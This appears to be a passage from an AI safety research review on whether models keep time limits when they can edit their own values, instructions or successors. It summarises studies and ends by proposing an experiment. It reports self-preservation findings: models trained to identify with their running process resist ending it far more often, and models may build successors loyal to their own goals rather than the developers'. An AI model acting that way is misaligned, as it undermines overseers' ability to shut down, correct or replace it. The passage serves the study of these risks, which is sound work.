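| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 often adopted prompts that led to worse answers by its previous standard, so it did not reliably foresee what its edits would do. The samples are small, and most of the Claude models' gains came from their first edit. The experiment began with empty prompts, so they contained no time limit for a model to keep or remove.

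In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) imposed values on an agent that repeatedly improved a program for each of six coding tasks. They restored a short statement of these values at the start of every session. A statement favouring openness to change raised the average score compared with having no values, while one favouring conservation lowered it. These differences became smaller when the agent could revise its values. This suggests that the original statements, none of which set a time limit, had less influence once the agent could edit them, but the scores alone don't show what it changed or why.

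A system's idea of what it is may matter as much as its stated values. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to identify with their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training texts contained no wishes or value judgments. Models that identified with the running process rejected a proposal to end it 52 percentage points more often than the original models. Developers who teach a system that it is only the present session, hoping to limit its concerns, might therefore give it a reason to prolong the session.

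Hao and Ho also report that models trained to identify with something that can exist in several copies tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a related test question about whether a model would make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Neither answer specifies how far ahead the successor should look.

#### Do language models have time weights?

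Experiments on time preferences give reason to doubt that language models have stable time weights. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that models discounted delayed rewards three to eight times less steeply than people. But this preference was unstable, since step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased toward the present and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones did not fit the expected pattern of discounting.

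A model's answer may also describe someone else's preference. *EconEvals* (2025) estimates an interest rate from a model's choices between 100 dollars now and a larger sum later, but asks the model to choose for a user. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model writes that it based its answer on how people usually discount and that it has no preference of its own. That explanation may not describe how the model produced the answer, but such tests don't necessarily reveal a goal that the model would protect.

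Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models respect a stated deadline. The models could choose 20,000 dollars in six months or at least 100,000 in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Only some of the leading commercial models chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time, and the smaller Claude models among them relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

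A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that measures whether a time limit survives when a model can edit its own goals, instructions or successor. To test this, researchers could put a deadline in a model's instructions, let the model rewrite them, and then offer it the same choice between the two sums. They would need a model that respects the deadline before the edit, which rules out many of the 30 models. They would also need a version in which the model can edit its instructions only after the deadline, because a realistic agent with a fixed end date should keep the limit before that date and be indifferent to it afterwards.
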